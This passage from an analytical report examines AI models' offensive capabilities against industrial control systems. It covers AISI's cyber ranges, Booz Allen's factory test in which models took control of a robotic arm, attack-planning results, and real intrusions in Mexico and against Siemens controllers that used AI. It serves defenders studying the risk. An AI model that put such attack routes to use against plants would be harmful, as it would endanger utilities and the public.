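The published results give much less support for transfer to VxWorks, QNX and similar products. Their code is closed and often runs on a chip and circuit board that a researcher has to buy. Forescout's test is the closest evidence, and it mostly shows the obstacles.

Armis attributed the small number of CVEs in VxWorks partly to researchers' lack of interest, which is a weaker protection against an AI model that can search all day for a few hundred dollars. ThreatRoundup's *PLC2Shell* (2026) reports that Limes Security, an industrial security company, found about 40 flaws in the CODESYS runtime, which more than 500 manufacturers use in over 10 million devices. The worst lets an intruder run code on a controller without logging in. ThreatRoundup credits the company with the findings, so they aren't evidence about AI, but AI could make this kind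 of search much cheaper.

CODESYS is also easier to study than most licensed code because versions of it run on Windows and Linux, so anyone testing those versions can use an ordinary computer without risking damage to a controller. Windows fixes were out by early December, and Linux fixes were due later that month. Suppliers of real-time systems are even better placed, since they have the source code and one corrected copy could eventually reach hundreds of products. AI vulnerability discovery probably transfers well for these suppliers, but so far it has probably transferred poorly for everyone else.

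### Makers' own code

Dragos's argument matters most for code that only one maker uses. Its results show that an OT company can use models to find real flaws in its own software. Nozomi Networks, which like Dragos is an OT monitoring company and does not make controllers, has joined Glasswing for the same purpose.

Dragos notes that developers built and tested most AI vulnerability discovery on IT systems, and OT companies were late to get access. In May 2026, Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* reported their complaints. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports that Anthropic extended Glasswing the next month to about 150 more organisations, including critical infrastructure providers. Constantin's *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to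 defend grids* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a programme for OT defenders, with 11 founding partners including Rockwell Automation and Hitachi. These companies could do for controllers what Dragos did for its monitoring software.

A model trained on ordinary C code should be able to recognize the mistakes in operational technology code, such as out-of-bounds memory reads. But it lacks a safe way to test them and information about what the equipment is for. If a pump starts two seconds late, for example, the delay may be a fault or deliberate, and the code may not show which.

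Repairs remain the bottleneck even if the searches go well. Sabin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that nobody has explained how partners in the October programme will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. Constantin quotes Anthropic's announcement as calling critical infrastructure "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

### Missing authentication

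AI vulnerability discovery adds least for controllers that accept commands from anyone who can reach them, because manuals and protocol specifications already describe many of these weaknesses. For example, a model that reported the missing password in every Modbus device would be correct but would find nothing new.

AI models have some room to find vulnerabilities in proprietary protocols that few outsiders have examined, though vendors would probably dispute the reports, as they disputed some of OT:ICEFALL's. The 30-day deadline doesn't suit these weaknesses either, and Anthropic accepts that flaws that require a specification change can't always be resolved that fast.

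Forescout makes the best case that vulnerability discovery will still matter for these controllers. Intruders have usually preferred the makers' own engineering commands because exploits took too much work. But an exploit can give an intruder deeper control than any command, including over safety functions, and more intruders may seek that control if AI makes exploits easier to develop. Triton's developers did the work themselves in 2017. For most attackers, though, an exposed controller with no password already offers as much control as they know how to use.

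## AI agents in simulated and real plant networks

An AI agent is a model that can run programs on a computer, read the results and choose its next step without a person. An agent that broke into the office network of the invented water works would still have to get through several machines, most of them running Windows or Linux, to reach the dosing pumps. It could therefore be very good at getting through those machines but unable to operate a controller. The ranges and laboratory tests below measure both abilities, though rarely in the same test.

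### The Cooling Tower range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built two cyber ranges: "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps on Cooling Tower, and no run got past the third step.

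The number of steps a model completes is a poor guide to how close it came to finishing. The best run on the company network completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but an expert would need only about six of the estimated 14 hours (43%) to get that far. A model that stops at step three of seven may still be far from reaching the equipment. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the test.

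In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not finish the Cooling Tower range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it got stuck in the office-computing sections, on the commodity computers in front of the simulated plant, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack control systems.

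A newer version of the same model did better a month later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. If the April version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, and the two versions were equally good, all three successes there would fall in the later batch by luck about one time in ten. The improvement on The Last Ones makes luck a less likely explanation.

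AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has access. Nobody monitors them, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Few plants have good monitoring either, so these conditions are more realistic for OT than they would be for a bank. A success in Cooling Tower shows that a model can get from ordinary computers to a simulated control system when nobody tries to stop it, but not how likely it would be to succeed against a staffed control room.

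### A hardened office network

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, contains no plant equipment despite its name. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for its corporate, management and research computers. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research computers. The range had strong protections and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in.

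OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title was presumably a fast run, since the model's median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models also did their own security research and devised new techniques, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

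The result came with several caveats, and they carry different weight for a plant:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the result describes what the models can do and not what a customer could get them to do.
- The range ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to the attack. Many plants are in the same position.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines, and the computers lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards. Plant computers are usually much further behind than that.
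- The network was entirely on the company's own premises. AISI calls this unusual for an office today, but it is still a fair description of many control rooms.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers that face outwards.

The router mistake in the test is the most serious one for this subject because plants rely on their network boundary more than on anything behind it, and the mistake let the models get around part of that boundary. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that a model can take over a well-run Windows network from the inside, but weaker evidence that it can break in from outside.

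Control of Windows accounts would help an intruder a lot in some plants. If a waterworks uses the same login system for its operator screens and its office, an intruder who becomes administrator in the office can also log in to the screens. Solsona Zea and colleagues recommend separate plant accounts partly for this reason.

It is unclear how well the models would do against human defenders who respond to an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on Irregular's own simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular also found no successful attacks on its fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict Zero Energy, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the two organisations built different targets.

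A recent exercise with human attackers suggests how much the defenders' response can change the outcome of an attack. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that CISA's own testers gained an initial foothold at a water facility and at a government organisation. The water facility quickly isolated and stopped the intrusion, while the government organisation received security alerts and did not act on them. Two sites prove little about either sector, but neither outcome could have occurred in a test range with no defenders on duty.

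### Booz Allen's factory

The consultancy Booz Allen ran the most realistic published test of the whole route, in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a stand-in for a manufacturing plant with hundreds of office and OT devices, including real controllers, a supervisory control system, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Engineers had divided the network into layers, as in a working factory. Booz Allen gave the models the address ranges they could work in, but no code, engineering documents or guidance about OT.

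The models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. For the last one, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In one run, a model went from a breach at the edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Under the rules, the models had to wait for a person's approval before taking any physical action.

"All eight" refers to the number of objectives, not the success rate per attempt, and some attempts failed. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls and other protections slowed the models or flagged their activity. The models often succeeded by changing their approach. One model altered the wrong copy of an operator display, found that the control room screens had not changed, worked out why, and then took over the screens.

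In the test, one gateway in the supervisory system already had open, logged-in connections to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Whoever controlled that gateway could send commands to all 14 without exploiting a flaw in any of them. In a real plant, the gateway would typically run on Windows or Linux.

None of this needed an unknown vulnerability. According to Pogorelec, the models matched equipment to weaknesses that were already public, wrote working exploits for some of them, and otherwise relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Skilled engineers could have done the same, but it would have taken several specialists days of work, while the models did it within a single run.

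That reliance on default passwords makes the result depend on how Booz Allen set up its factory. The attackers in the Polish case failed at exactly the operator screens that had a different password. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, and it chose the test's objectives and decided what counted as meeting them. Using real controllers makes the test much stronger, because a simulation can leave out whatever would have stopped an attack.

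### Plans, reconstructed attacks and a contest

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested only how well AI models plan attacks. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan how an attacker could reach a stated objective in an industrial system. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Frenos did not name the models.

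Three other models that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, far below the 90%. The best foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, reached 36.2%, while the best American one reached 5.2%. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so the 36.2% may be the figure that defenders should watch.

A model that plans an attack well may still fail to carry it out. If a plan has seven steps that each work 80% of the time on real equipment, a model that writes a sound plan in 90% of attempts would complete the attack about 19% of the time. An agent can retry a failed step, which raises the figure, and a defender can notice the failure, which lowers it. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas expects a better one would have improved their scores.

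Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wanted to repeat known attacks quickly, so that a plant could change its defences and check whether the change had worked. They used a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for CISA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours, and that the laboratory estimates a person would have needed several weeks.

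Claude had a great deal of help from the researchers, who supplied ready-made tools and wrote software around the model that turned plain-language requests into attack steps. Its one notable improvisation was in Windows, where it switched to another known method after a tool for getting past a security feature failed. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025, so the work is old by the standards of this field. The estimate that a person would need several weeks for the same job is the laboratory's own judgement, and nobody timed a person doing it.

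Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, entered its CAI software in Dragos's 2025 contest for OT specialists. The software ran on the company's own model and finished in the top ten. Contests of this type award points for solving puzzles, such as working out from recorded network traffic what an intruder did. The company's case study lists a security researcher as the user and presents the software as support for human teams, so it was not working entirely alone. The puzzles test much of the knowledge an OT investigator needs, but a wrong answer can't damage a pump or breaker.

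| Test | Who ran it | What they simulated | Help the model had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | AISI | Seven-step attack on a control system | Access to the network; no defenders | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | AISI | Hardened office network, no plant | Safeguards off; extra access by mistake; no responders | Every completed run, for two models |
| Factory laboratory, October 2026 | Booz Allen | Manufacturing plant with real controllers | Address ranges only; human approval for physical actions | All eight objectives |
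| Attack planning, October 2026 | Frenos | Industrial targets, on paper | Information about the targets | Roughly 90% for the best three of ten models |
| Attack reconstruction, summer 2025 | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Water treatment plant | Purpose-built software and tools | Three hours, against an estimated several weeks |
| OT contest, 2025 | Dragos; entrant from Alias Robotics | Puzzles about industrial systems | A human user | Top ten |

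The organisations chose different models, budgets and definitions of success, so the rows can't be ranked. Only Cooling Tower and the factory laboratory tested the whole route from ordinary computers to control equipment, and nobody tried to remove the attacker in either test.

### An intrusion at a Mexican water utility

The best-documented real case predates most of these tests. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to study the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

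The intruder used Claude to plan the work and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. After breaking into the utility's office network in January, the intruder told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connected the office to the industrial systems and rated it a valuable target. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had set out to attack operational technology or knew much about it.

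Claude then read the maker's documentation and tried many times to guess the server's password. Every attempt failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

No new vulnerability was involved. Dragos found that the techniques were well known and publicly documented, and that the AI's contribution was speed. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network and kept improving it as parts failed, doing in hours what would have taken days or weeks. It also recognised the industrial server within hours of gaining access to the office network, which normally takes people much longer.

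Dragos concludes that defences that only keep intruders out will become less effective, and that utilities also need monitoring. That may well be true, but Dragos sells monitoring, and in this case a password kept the intruder out. The choice of target is more troubling. Many criminals have had access to an office network without noticing, or caring, that it led to a plant. If intruders learn of the connection whenever they ask an AI model for a survey, more of them will try to reach the plant.

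### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The other field case starts at the controller and involves no office network. In August 2026 the NSA and four other US agencies warned that intruders were looking for exposed or poorly protected Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The intruders used AI to write scripts that could read and change a controller's memory and control program, and they disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software.

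The agencies describe known vulnerabilities, outdated software and missing or default passwords, but no new flaws. They think the intruders were probably testing scripts against particular controller models and learning about the sites to prepare for later disruption. The warning also covers Siemens' safety versions of the controllers, though the agencies don't report tampering with any safety system.

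The NSA and its partners think AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write a working attack script for a controller. It is hard to tell how much of the saving is due to AI. The scripts build on free, public code that already communicates with Siemens controllers, so the intruders did not have to work out the protocol, and neither would a competent programmer without AI. The gain is largest for someone who isn't a competent programmer.

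Neither intrusion depended on AI to discover vulnerabilities. In Mexico, AI helped an intruder move through commodity software to the edge of the plant, while in the United States it helped intruders use OT-specific weaknesses that had been public for years.

### Is process knowledge still a barrier?

Many OT specialists argue that reaching a controller is the easy part, and that an attacker must understand the machinery to do serious harm. A Kaspersky review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 attributed most failed attempts to a lack of this knowledge. Help Net Security reports that only a handful of the attacks reached the machinery.

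*How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports the opposing view, that AI now supplies the knowledge needed to attack OT. The experts it cites say the expertise and effort required used to discourage many hackers, and that new models have lowered this barrier dramatically while also giving defenders help they never had before. Jay Deen, the Dragos analyst who studied the Mexican case, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had quickly made sense of an unfamiliar environment with no earlier OT-specific context.

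The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Manuals explain what a product is, how its protocol works and what it normally controls. Models evidently know this material or can look it up, so the need for this kind of knowledge is largely no longer a barrier. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model that had received no OT guidance picked out a protective relay, flagged it as critical to safety, and worked out a way to exploit the messages it was sending. In Mexico, Claude recognised an industrial gateway.

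Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get. At the invented water works, an intruder who controlled the engineering workstation would find control programs, set points and screen layouts, which a model can read much faster than a person. The files might not record that the dosing pump has a mechanical limit, or that staff test the water by hand every morning. Booz Allen's models learned the layout of a factory they had never seen, which is evidence that an agent can build up this knowledge from inside. But the factory was a laboratory, without the undocumented repairs and habits that build up over 20 years of operation.

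Causing lasting physical damage also requires understanding how the process will behave when pushed outside its limits and how the safety systems will react. There is little published evidence on whether models have this understanding. Moving a robotic arm shows that a model can control the arm, but none of the tests required a model to wreck equipment protected by independent safety systems. Frenos came closest to testing this kind of reasoning, but only on paper. Dragos wrote after the Mexican case that current models do not provide new OT-specific capabilities, and Booz Allen's October results, which involved default passwords and ordinary engineering functions, are consistent with that.

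The need for process knowledge probably still protects plants against precise sabotage like Stuxnet, but it is little reassurance against cruder attacks. Intruders disrupted water supplies in Minnesota and locked utilities elsewhere out of their controllers without any sign that they understood water treatment deeply. An AI agent that can reach a controller and stop it already knows enough for this kind of attack.

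Attackers can also do damage because they don't understand a system. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so a failed attack may still interrupt a service. Forescout's test ruined a controller even with an expert guiding the models, and an agent working by trial and error in a live plant would have no spare controller to replace one it ruined.
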